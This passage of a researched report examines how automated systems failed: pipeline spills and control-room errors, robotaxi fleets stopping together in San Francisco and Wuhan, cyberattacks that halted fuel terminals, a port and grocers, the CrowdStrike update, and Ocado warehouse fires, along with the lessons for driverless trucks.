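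In 1991, Enbridge's controllers had also blamed column separation, as well as faulty instruments, while pumping oil through a ruptured line in Minnesota for more than an hour. After that spill of 1.7 million gallons, the company required staff to shut a line down if they could not explain or resolve abnormal readings within ten minutes. At Marshall, a shift lead instead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time for refilling the pipe. The NTSB concluded that exceeding the ten-minute limit had become accepted practice. Enbridge's spill-response plan assumed that the control room would recognise a leak and close the valves within eight minutes.

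The regional manager was reassured by the lack of reports from Marshall. "We haven't had any phone calls," he told the shift lead. The first resident had called 911 about the smell almost 13 hours earlier, and others had called since, but the dispatchers did not contact Enbridge.

During the first restart, the leak-detection software did not account for closed valves at one pump station, which produced extra signs of column separation. This helps to explain the mistake, but the near-zero pressure beyond Marshall and the missing oil did not depend on the software's model.

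### A control system that stopped responding: Bellingham, 1999

On 10 June 1999, controllers at the Olympic Pipe Line Company in Washington State lost the use of their SCADA system as the pressure in a petrol pipeline rose. Enbridge's controllers, by contrast, could see their readings and operate their pumps.

Six months earlier, Olympic had finished a new terminal, Bayview. The NTSB (2002) explained in its safety letter that the pipeline could run at much higher pressure than the terminal could withstand, so Olympic fitted devices to protect the terminal's piping. A block valve at the inlet also closed when pressure inside the terminal rose too high. It did so 41 times between December and June, according to *Peril in Pipeline* (2012), an unsigned blog post that relays the NTSB's findings.

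In the Bellingham pipeline accident, a valve closed at 3:24:53 p.m. Post Alley's *The Swiss Cheese Scenario* (2024) recounts that pressure in the pipeline then jumped from 215 to nearly 1,500 pounds per square inch, and the pipe split at a weak point near a creek in Bellingham. The NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington* (2002) puts the rupture at about 3:28. The NTSB's summary gives the loss as about 237,000 gallons of petrol, which caught fire an hour and a half later and burned along about a mile and a half of the creek. Two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died.

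According to slides from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline safety regulator, someone added historical records to the computer running the pipeline, and the system stopped responding while pressure built up. The controllers could not follow conditions properly or send commands in time to relieve the pressure.

The cause of the computer's slowdown is less certain. MITRE (2007), an American research organisation, reported that an administrator may have been programming new reports on the live system. Key employees refused to answer questions, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Someone had deleted the records entered just before the slowdown, supposedly to fix the problem, and the logs for the period were missing.

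MITRE called the unresponsive system the "proximate cause" of the rupture, but the NTSB (2002) named several probable causes, including excavation damage to the pipe and inadequate inspection. The NTSB's account is more convincing because the block valve had closed dozens of times before without breaking the pipe. The rupture required both a weakened pipe and a pressure rise that nobody could control.

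The valve closed as its designers intended and protected the terminal, but the stop was unsafe for the pipeline upstream because the moving petrol had nowhere to go. Whether a shutdown is fail-safe depends on how much of the connected system the designer considers.

At Bellingham, a remote supervisor using the same SCADA system would have been as helpless as the controllers, because the fault disabled the display and the controls at the same time.

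### The same delay offshore, 2021 and 2023

Lapses similar to the one at Marshall occurred in two later spills. On 1 October 2021 controllers received a leak alarm from an underwater pipeline off Huntington Beach, California, which ships' anchors had struck. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* describes how the controllers shut down and restarted the line seven times over the next 13 hours while they tried to find out what was wrong with the alarms. They finally shut it down at 6:04 the next morning, and a boat crew confirmed the spill two hours later. The NTSB estimated that 588 barrels, or roughly 25,000 gallons, had spilled. WorkBoat's *NTSB recommendations following 2021 oil leak off California coast* (2023) reported the agency's finding that insufficient training had contributed to the delay.

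The 2023 spill, in the Gulf of Mexico off Louisiana, was larger than the one at Marshall. On 15 November, a connector on Third Coast Infrastructure's pipeline lost its seal after the pipe moved, and about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil escaped. According to the NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, adopted in June 2025, SCADA data indicated a leak for more than 11 hours, but the system raised no leak alarm. The controller was unsure whether the data were accurate and left the line running.

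The pipeline controller noticed pressure changes about 45 minutes into a shift that began at 6 p.m., according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025). The shutdown came nearly 13 hours after the first hint of a problem. In a notice to the operator, PHMSA (2026) said the release lasted more than nine hours. PHMSA also blamed the company for lacking proper emergency procedures, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported.

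Third Coast has since added a leak alarm and said it was installing leak-detection software. These changes address the missing warning but are only a partial remedy, because the controllers at Marshall and Huntington Beach received leak alarms and decided they were false.

### Choosing an independent check

The Buncefield accident is a strong argument for a second instrument that acts without waiting for a person. An inquiry into the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion concluded that overfill protection should be separate from normal monitoring and should not rely on operators responding to alarms, and the Competent Authority endorsed this conclusion. The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* also called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel in its tanks, and the industry later agreed on stricter standards.

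Tank 912 had a second instrument meant to act automatically, but it failed because the people who installed and tested it did not understand its lever. An automatic safeguard still needs someone to confirm, after every test or repair, that it can work.

A person watching the screens is not necessarily an adequate check on the instruments. Enbridge had operators, shift leads, an analyst and an on-call supervisor involved in the restarts, and adding people mostly gave them more reasons to defer to one another. Some of them suspected a leak, but Enbridge's procedures did not require staff to rule one out before restarting, even though the NTSB noted that a rupture is far more serious than column separation. Such a requirement would have kept the line shut until someone had inspected it or found other evidence that it was intact.

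Software could also have enforced the ten-minute limit by shutting off the pumps. At the average pumping rate of the two restarts, and provided that nobody tried again, the pumps would have put about 75,000 gallons into the broken pipe, a ninth of what the staff pumped.

Shutting down a pipeline automatically after every leak alarm would create its own problems. Enbridge's analysts averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about such alarms per shift in 2010, and most of the alarms were apparently false. Stopping a pipeline also changes the pressure inside it. The pipe at Marshall broke during a routine shutdown, and the one at Bellingham broke after a valve closed. A sensible automatic response would therefore slow or stop the pumps in a planned order rather than simply close the nearest valve.

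These investigations show that experienced people can keep believing a wrong explanation across several shifts, even when they have the evidence available. As with the vehicle crashes, the investigations cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

### Control by AI with no operator

An AI controller connected only to the gauge on Tank 912 would have received the same false level reading as the supervisors. It could have found the fault by comparing the level with the incoming flow, but so could a simple discrepancy alarm. Either would have needed flow data, which the depot's staff did not have, and a way to stop the pipeline, whose stop button was not connected.

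The Marshall rupture is harder to interpret. Software would not lose information at a shift change, and it could have checked the terrain and the missing volume within seconds. But engineers might train a model on the company's past alarms, most of which would be labelled as something like "column separation" or "instrument fault", with very few from ruptures. The model could then misread ruptures as the staff did, and do so on every line at once. Enbridge had no such model, so the investigation offers no direct evidence for this, but a developer would need to test for it with simulated ruptures during start-up and shutdown.

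Removing the operators would also remove people who sometimes notice what the instruments miss. In several of these accidents, people outside the control room confirmed the release: a gas-utility worker at Marshall, a boat crew off California, and members of the public and waiting tanker drivers at Buncefield. A depot that loaded driverless tankers at night would have no drivers to see or smell the vapour. It would need gas detectors that could stop the incoming fuel automatically, and someone would have to test those too.

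## Fleets that stopped together: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

Stopping to ask for help is a sound rule for a driverless car that cannot determine whether it is safe to go on. The wait is short if a remote worker is free, and other drivers can go around one stopped car. One remote team can serve a large fleet because the cars normally need help at different times.

The arrangement fails when one event confuses hundreds of cars at once. Requests then arrive faster than the staff can answer them, so each car waits longer, and the waiting cars block the road. The blockage creates more unusual situations, which can lead to more requests. A fleet can obstruct a city in this way without any car breaking down or violating its own rules.

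Large numbers of robotaxis stopped on a single evening in San Francisco in December 2025, and the same happened in Wuhan, China, in March 2026. Both fleets used learned models to drive, but the published evidence in each case suggests that the cause lay in systems the cars shared.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic signals. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing with California's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026).

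Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks remote staff to confirm that it may cross, and it waits until someone replies. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a company post from days after the blackout, explained that this check dated from early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation spiked and staff fell behind in answering them.

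The times below come from Waymo's filing and the city's response to it, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and by Waymo's account its cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arrive at the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power, and city dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
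| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests climb well above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city of problems with driverless cars reach their peak |

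The backlog does not explain the whole sequence. A car was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before requests rose sharply, and dispatchers were already calling the hotline by mid-afternoon. Either some cars stopped early for other reasons, or the difficulties began sooner than Waymo recognised.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately, probably because cars returning to a depot still had to cross intersections where the traffic lights were out. The same blackout also disrupted some of the Waymo buildings that supported the fleet.

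Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco noted, and the average across 829 cars was about two stops each. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

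The total includes waits in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals. It also omits durations, so a two-minute wait counts the same as blocking a junction for an hour. Waymo at first withheld the total. In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had told the commission only that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

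SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. SFMTA cautioned that its staff had put emergency work ahead of record-keeping, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The 40-minute ambulance delay is the clearest harm, because the record links it to a particular car.

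Photographs and videos also showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed out that staff may need to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. If the car at the front is waiting for an answer, a prompt reply to the car behind it does not help. He also speculated that poor sorting of requests could make the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

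Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that other experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Waymo later attributed the stoppage to the backlog, and nothing published since has confirmed a lost connection. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. This fits Waymo's account that the cars waited as designed and the company had too little capacity to answer them.

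At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had about 70 remote staff for a fleet of about 3,000 cars across the country. That is about one person for every 43 cars, but the ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 70 work at once, how often cars request help and how long each response takes. Waymo also said it had not suspended the service sooner because it wanted riders to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had proved too optimistic.

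Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out. In a marked area the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told the hearing, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company has also trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say how many staff it had added for emergencies, and at the hearing it would not commit to connecting the fire department's "avoid the area" notices to its software.

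The new instruction deals directly with the cause of the backlog, and the thousands of successful crossings make it reasonable. But it removes a person who might have caught a car's mistake at a dark junction. Because it goes to every car in the marked area, an error in marking that area could change the behaviour of many cars at once. A different emergency would also produce different questions. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. He and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size.

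### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, ran about 400 cars in Wuhan. About 100 of them stopped in the road on the evening of 31 March.

The police statement gave only an outline of what happened. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reported that calls about immobile cars began at around 8:57 p.m. Based on a preliminary investigation, the police attributed the stoppage to a system failure. They said that all the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt.

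The number of cars is less certain. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the figure of "at least 100" came from a traffic officer in a video published by a news outlet. Other press estimates range from "dozens" to 200.

One passenger told a Chinese newspaper that his car had stopped on an elevated road with large lorries speeding past on both sides, and that his calls for help from the car failed. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, but he still did not dare to get out, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong report. The car could evidently still steer and drive, so at least in that case something other than a mechanical fault had kept it in the lane.

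Press reports also mention rear-end collisions, which the police statement does not. The two are compatible, since a minor collision may injure nobody, but the reports don't give the number of crashes or any details about them.

There are two explanations for the stoppage. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days later, attributed it to a loss of contact between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, the remote computers that support the fleet. By this account, the loss triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was. Customer-service staff also blamed the network when passengers called that night, although they may have known little about the cause.

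The other explanation is that a person stopped the cars. *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a report by Taiwan's NOWnews citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, described a preliminary finding that a Baidu engineer, without authorisation, ordered moving cars to stop in order to collect data. *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường, Trung Quốc dừng cấp phép*, a report by Vietnam's Kiến Thức, contains the same claim but adds little support because it may rest on the same original reporting.

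The two explanations call for different remedies. If the cars lost their connection, they needed a way to reach a safer place without it. If an engineer stopped them, the connection may have been working, and Baidu needed limits on who could send commands to the fleet and how many cars each command could reach at once. Testing the command on one parked car first would have taken little effort.

Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan on 1 April. The central government then stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026). Permits were in force again by 23 July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). A new Chinese standard, mandatory once approved, would require vehicles to cope on their own when communications or remote help fail.

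In early August people could again order cars in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) described a partial return, in outlying areas with simpler traffic, and reported that some users in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the investigation's findings, and NOWnews reported that a final report was due by the end of May. But on 5 September FintecDaily wrote that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether the cars that returned in August could stop the same way again. Baidu's updated terms of service list network and power failures among the risks that riders accept, which shows that the company considers such failures foreseeable.

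### A study of stopping failures

Smaller stoppages preceded these two. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 publicly documented incidents, mostly from news reports, a legislative hearing and San Francisco's official filings. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In another, several cars in Austin, Texas, pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

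The study, published in June, sorts the incidents by the part of the driving system that fell short:

- Perception covers failures to recognise what is happening, such as a car driving through an emergency scene and into fallen wires.
- Planning covers poor choices about what to do, such as the places where the Austin cars pulled over.
- Control covers failures in carrying out or managing the vehicle's movement. The researchers put the North Beach stoppage here, because the cars could not clear the road.

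Seven of the 11 incidents carry two of these labels, so the labels do not separate causes cleanly. Tandon and colleagues conclude that driverless vehicles need to understand people better, for example by following a police officer's gestures or spoken instructions. That would have helped in several of their cases, because an officer who can wave a stalled car out of the way does not need to wait on a hotline.

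The sample is too small and too uneven to show which failure is most common. Five of the incidents come from a single hearing in 2024, and one involves a delivery robot. Some, such as the car that drove away from police officers, are not stopping failures. The researchers acknowledge that the table covers only a small part of the problem and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently.

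The categories also fit the two large outages poorly, because they cover only faults inside one vehicle. Neither outage is in the table, though the text briefly mentions cars stopping in a power cut. In San Francisco, the cars generally recognised the dark signals and had a workable plan for crossing them, but the shared remote service could not keep up. In Wuhan, the fault may have been in a cloud connection or an engineer's command.

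Tandon and colleagues also recommend more remote guidance, though they list scaling remote assistance among the problems still to solve. More guidance helps when a single car has trouble, but in San Francisco it would have added to the load unless the staff had grown with it.

### What carries over to heavy trucks

Driverless trucks share the features that allowed one event to stop many robotaxis. A developer's trucks run similar software, and they may rely on the same remote staff, maps and data links. A wrong map, a faulty update or a failed mobile network could therefore affect trucks hundreds of miles apart.

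Traffic lights that lose power are a smaller danger to automated trucks, because the main lanes of a motorway have none, although trucks meet some between the motorway and a depot. A storm is more likely to stop a fleet. It could put every truck on the Dallas–Houston route outside its operational design domain within the same hour, and they would all need somewhere to stop. The Austin cars faced a similar problem on city roads.

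A badly placed stop is more dangerous on a motorway. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a vehicle braking equally hard needs nearly seven times the distance to stop from 65 miles an hour as from 25. At 65 miles an hour, a driver who first notices a stationary truck 300 feet ahead has about three seconds before reaching it. The two BlueCruise crashes were deadly collisions with stationary vehicles at such speeds.

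A loaded truck generally needs a longer distance to stop than a car, so it has to begin stopping earlier. An instruction to halt at once may leave it in its current lane. Whether it can reach a shoulder first depends on how its developers designed the stop.

Wuhan is the closer comparison because some of the Apollo Go cars stopped on ring roads, which the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* describes as elevated roads without traffic lights, built to move traffic quickly. One car stood in a middle lane with vehicles passing on both sides. Nobody was hurt, which is encouraging, but a single evening is too little evidence to estimate how often such a stop would kill someone, especially if the stopped vehicle were a heavy truck.

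An American tractor and trailer are also about 70 feet long, the length of four or five cars, and need a long stretch of clear shoulder. Two trucks stopped side by side could close a two-lane motorway carriageway. Drivers behind them may be miles from the next exit, whereas city drivers can often turn into another street.

Driverless truck fleets are still small. Waymo had 829 cars in one part of one city, while Aurora had about 30 trucks early in 2026, spread over routes hundreds of miles long. If Aurora's trucks all stopped at once, they would probably create scattered hazards rather than a jam. That would change if developers put thousands of trucks on the same few corridors, as Aurora plans to.

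A driverless truck with an empty cab has no passengers to trap in traffic, but it also has nobody to move it or report that it has stopped in a bad place. In San Francisco, emergency workers could get into some of the stalled cars and drive them away. A highway patrol would need someone qualified to drive a heavy truck, or a large tow vehicle, for every truck that could not restart.

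## Shutdowns of automated fuel terminals, ports and warehouses

A fuel depot with full tanks, working pumps and a driver waiting at the loading rack still can't fill a truck if the terminal software can't check the order or record the delivery. Ports with working cranes have stopped operating for similar reasons, as have warehouses full of groceries.

In most of the cases below, a cyberattack disabled software and left the machinery undamaged. None of the accounts lists a learned model as a cause. The cases concern dependence on automation of any kind and what happened when people had to take over the work.

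### Eleven German fuel terminals, 2022

On 29 January 2022 the German fuel trader Mabanaft and Oiltanking, a storage business with the same parent company, discovered a cyberattack on their IT systems. The companies jointly reported that Oiltanking Deutschland's terminals were "operating with limited capacity" and that it had declared force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company from obligations it cannot meet because of events beyond its control (Mabanaft, 2022).

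S&P Global's *German oil terminals, tank farms operating at 'limited capacity' after cyber attack* (2022) listed 11 terminals, which could hold 2.375 million cubic metres of fuel and handled 18.2 million tonnes in 2020. That tonnage was about 15 to 20 per cent of German oil demand, according to Bloomberg data in Insurance Journal's *German Fuel Storage Firm Mabanaft Still Unable to Restore Operations After Cyber* (2022). Computer Weekly's *German fuel supplier taken offline in cyber attack* (2022) gave 13 sites and 155 million tonnes a year, but that is more than Germany's total oil demand on Bloomberg's figures.

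Traders told S&P Global that many tankers could not load because loading was largely automated. Ten days after the attack, Shell still could not load trucks at Oiltanking Deutschland's depots, and some barge operators could not get fuel out of storage for the Rhine (Insurance Journal, 2022).

Recovery took longer than people in the market expected. One trader guessed on 1 February that the disruption might last 7 to 14 days. Argus Media's *Cyberattack drives up European product margins* gave 10 February as the earliest date for loading to resume. The first restart test in Hamburg failed on 11 February, and the company postponed further tests until 15 February. Bloomberg's *Hacked German Fuel Firm Is Restarting Deliveries From Hamburg* (2022) reported soon afterwards that Mabanaft had supplied a customer from Hamburg and that, according to one source, all loading there had resumed. The restart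 came about two and a half weeks after the attack. The accounts give no restart dates for the terminals in other cities.

Drivers noticed little of the attack. The head of BSI, Germany's IT security agency, said it had affected 233 filling stations, mostly in the north, or 1.7 per cent of the national total, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattackers Target Key Fuel-Distribution Firms in Europe*. Some could not take credit cards. *IT-Bedrohungslage in Bezug auf industrielle Steuerungssysteme und kritische Infrastrukturen* (Arians, Korn and colleagues, 2022), a report for the German environment ministry, adds that the stations could not update their prices automatically. The figure of 233 therefore covers stations with some kind of disruption, and none of the sources cited here gives the number that ran out of fuel.

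Shell kept its stations supplied by sending trucks to other depots, according to a statement to Reuters reported in SiliconANGLE's *Cyberattack on German fuel and oil distributors disrupts operations* (2022). Aral, which has about 2,300 stations, also switched to other sources. Arians and colleagues say the effect was small because 26 companies were active in tank storage logistics in Germany and could cover the lost capacity.

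Rerouting still cost money, and the force majeure clause probably left much of that cost with customers. Shell had to find other supply, and barges waited for days. Petrol and diesel prices also rose in Hamburg. Argus Media noted that low refinery output and tension between Russia and Ukraine had already tightened the European market, so the attack can explain only part of the price rise. Neither company gave a total for its losses in these accounts.

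### Whether staff could load by hand

Reports disagreed about how much work staff could do without the software. Malwarebytes' *Cyberattack on fuel supplier causes supply chain disruption* (2022) said the truck-loading systems could not be operated manually. Other reports described a complete standstill, while the company reported limited capacity. Argus Media wrote that loading was still possible but slower because staff were preparing documents by hand.

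Most of the disagreement disappears when the German terminals are considered separately from the Dutch and Belgian ones. Argus Media's *Cyberattack causing problems at ARA storage terminals* (2022) reports simultaneous problems at at least six terminals in Amsterdam, Terneuzen, Ghent and Antwerp. The main loss there was the software that prepares the documents for each cargo. Argus Media's remark about manual documents follows its description of these ports, and the article also says that the German terminals had yet to resume loading.

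Oiltanking had no manual method of loading tank trucks in Germany that worked on a useful scale. Arians and colleagues found that the attack had hit all of the company's loading and unloading systems in the country and that trucks could no longer load. A single delivery from Hamburg in mid-February made the news, which would have been unlikely if staff had been able to fill even a modest share of the trucks by hand.

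Loading by hand may still have been physically possible, since a person can open a valve. But the software at a loading rack also does the metering, blending and safety checks. Staff would have needed a safe substitute for each of these, and it appears that nobody had one ready. The company did not specify what "limited capacity" meant. It may have referred to storage, to transfers that did not use the truck racks, or to a few sites that could still load.

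The Dutch and Belgian terminals recovered sooner. *Oil shipments in European oil hub delayed after cyber attacks* (Payne, 2022) reported delays of up to a week for tankers and barges. Several sources told Staden-Coats and Gupte (2022) of "massive issues" in Antwerp, but one trader there said loading had partly resumed at one terminal by 3 February. Many barges went to other terminals nearby.

It is unclear whether one attack reached all 17 terminals or several companies had separate incidents. Evos had recently bought some of the affected sites from Oiltanking, and Malwarebytes suggested that they still used the same or similar software. If so, this was a common-cause failure across companies, and a customer who split its business between Oiltanking and Evos to reduce risk would have gained little.

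### A pipeline stopped by its operator: Colonial, 2021

The Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the US Gulf coast to the east coast. S&P Global put the pipeline's deliveries at more than 100 million gallons a day, roughly six times what the 11 German terminals handled on an average day in 2020.

On the morning of 7 May 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on a company computer. Little more than an hour later, staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of the pipeline. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that they did so to keep the attack from reaching the systems that control the line. CNN reported that the company was also concerned that it might not be able to charge customers correctly, because the attack had disabled its billing system. Colonial shut the pipeline down as a precaution while the control system still worked,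 whereas Oiltanking's terminals lost the ability to load trucks.

Shutting down the pipeline was a reasonable precaution given what the staff knew that morning, because a false reading or command can be far more dangerous than a few days without deliveries. Restarting took much longer than stopping. Colonial began to restart the line on the evening of 12 May, after about five and a half days, and reported normal operations on 15 May. In the meantime, it ran one section, from North Carolina to Maryland, under manual control while the fuel stored along it lasted.

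In 2022 PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million against Colonial, largely because the company had not planned adequately for shutting down and restarting the line by hand. PHMSA argued that this failure had contributed to the fuel shortages. Colonial evidently had some people who could run part of the line manually, but no tested plan for running all of it.

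At the peak, GasBuddy, a company that tracks petrol prices, counted about 16,000 filling stations without fuel. In Washington, D.C., nearly nine in ten stations were empty. GasBuddy estimated that Americans bought 20 per cent more petrol on 10 May, the first Monday of the shutdown, than a week earlier. In five south-eastern states the increase was about 40 per cent.

Buying on that scale can empty stations even without an interruption in supply. If a station normally holds enough petrol for five days and sales rise by 40 per cent, the petrol lasts a little over three and a half days, less than the time Colonial was shut. Most of the extra petrol sits in cars' tanks, where other customers can't buy it.

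Florida is the best evidence that panic buying caused some of the shortages. Most of its petrol arrives by ship, so the shutdown had little direct effect on its supply, yet stations there also ran dry. In Washington, the shortage was worst about two days after the restart. This is weaker evidence, because fuel moves through the pipeline at roughly walking pace and the missed deliveries would have taken days to make up anyway. A shortage of tank-truck drivers also made it harder to refill stations quickly. The federal government relaxed the limits on drivers' working hours in 17 states and the capital, which helped deliveries but did not reduce demand.

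Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered bitcoin worth about $2.3 million. Much of the harm fell on people outside the company, who queued for fuel and paid more for it. The average American petrol price passed $3 a gallon that week for the first time since 2014.

### The port of Nagoya, 2023

Nagoya is Japan's largest port by cargo volume. Its container terminals share one computer system, which records each container's location and handles its arrival and departure. The system failed early on 4 July 2023 after a ransomware attack, and the terminals stopped moving containers on and off trucks.

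The cranes still worked, but a container yard depends on its records. Containers look alike and stand in stacks, so a crane driver who doesn't know where one is may have to move many others to find it. Staff could in principle have kept a paper list, but only by starting from an accurate record of the yard when the system failed.

The terminals resumed work during the afternoon and evening of 6 July, about two and a half days after the failure. Japan's transport ministry later counted 37 ships delayed by up to about a day and estimated that the stoppage had held up some 20,000 containers. Toyota, which ships parts through Nagoya, suspended work at an export packaging line but kept its car plants running. The shortness of the stoppage probably limited the disruption more than any spare port capacity did, since a manufacturer with a few days of parts in stock can wait that long.

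### Orders on paper: United Natural Foods and Asahi, 2025

United Natural Foods is an American grocery wholesaler and the main distributor for the supermarket chain Whole Foods. It found unauthorised activity on its network on 5 June 2025 and took systems offline. Its warehouses still had food, but staff no longer received the electronic orders showing what to pick and where to send it. Employees and customers used paper and other workarounds, but shelves emptied in some shops. The company restored its main ordering and invoicing systems by 26 June.

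The company estimated that the incident had cost it $350 million to $400 million in sales and $50 million to $60 million in net income, and it expected insurance to cover much of the damage. Its sales are normally about $31 billion a year, or $1.8 billion in three weeks, so it lost roughly a fifth of its usual sales over that period. Some of its systems came back before the three weeks ended, so the paper process alone probably handled less than four-fifths of normal trade, though still a good deal more than Oiltanking's truck racks did.

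A cyberattack on 29 September 2025 disabled the Japanese brewer Asahi's ordering and shipping systems in Japan. The company stopped production at most of its Japanese plants, although the attack had not damaged the brewing equipment. A brewery that can't ship its beer soon runs out of space to store it. Staff began taking orders by telephone, fax and paper, and all six of Asahi's Japanese breweries were producing again by 2 October.

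Electronic ordering returned only in early December, about nine weeks after the attack, and Asahi did not expect normal distribution until February 2026. In October, while orders were processed manually, sales at Asahi's Japanese beer business were more than 90 per cent of their level a year earlier, but soft-drink sales were only about 60 per cent. The company had given priority to its leading products. People taking orders with telephones and forms can manage large quantities of a few popular beers, but a long list of drinks in mixed loads requires many more decisions per truck.

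Rival brewers took some of the displaced orders but soon reached their own limits, and Kirin, Sapporo and Suntory restricted or suspended sales of some year-end gift sets. Other suppliers can replace a missing company only up to their spare capacity, and in a concentrated industry one large failure can use it up.

### A faulty update: CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates over the internet. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out an update that crashed Windows machines around the world. No attacker was involved. BSI (2024) lists the resulting outages among the notable incidents in its annual report.

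The fault arose because the update required the program to examine 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it should not have touched, and Windows shut down as a safeguard. CrowdStrike's checks before release did not catch the mismatch, and the company sent the update to all the affected machines at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

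CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not start properly, so they could not receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, often in person. CrowdStrike said about 99 per cent of the computers running its Windows software were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

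The Baltic Hub container terminal in Gdańsk, Poland, asked customers not to send containers while it dealt with the CrowdStrike outage. Airlines had the most visible trouble. Most recovered within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the number of changes. Delta put its loss at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, which denied responsibility for the length of the disruption. Delta's backlog resembles the one that trapped Waymo's cars in San Francisco, because both services were designed for a normal number of problems and received too many at once.

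A spare computer does not protect against this kind of failure if it runs the same security software and takes the same updates. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing updates in stages, which does provide protection. The same precaution would apply to driverless trucks.

### Fires in Ocado's robot warehouses, 2019 and 2021

Ocado, a British online grocer, stores goods in crates stacked beneath a large metal grid. Robots drive across the top of the grid and lift crates out. The stacks have no aisles between them, which saves a lot of space but prevents employees from walking in to pick orders if the robots stop.

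In February 2019 a fire destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover, in southern England. The fire began with an electrical fault where a robot was charging its battery. The warehouse had handled about 30,000 orders a week, roughly a tenth of Ocado's capacity. Ocado moved what work it could to its other warehouses. It recorded a cost of nearly £100 million, much of it insured, and reopened the site in 2021.

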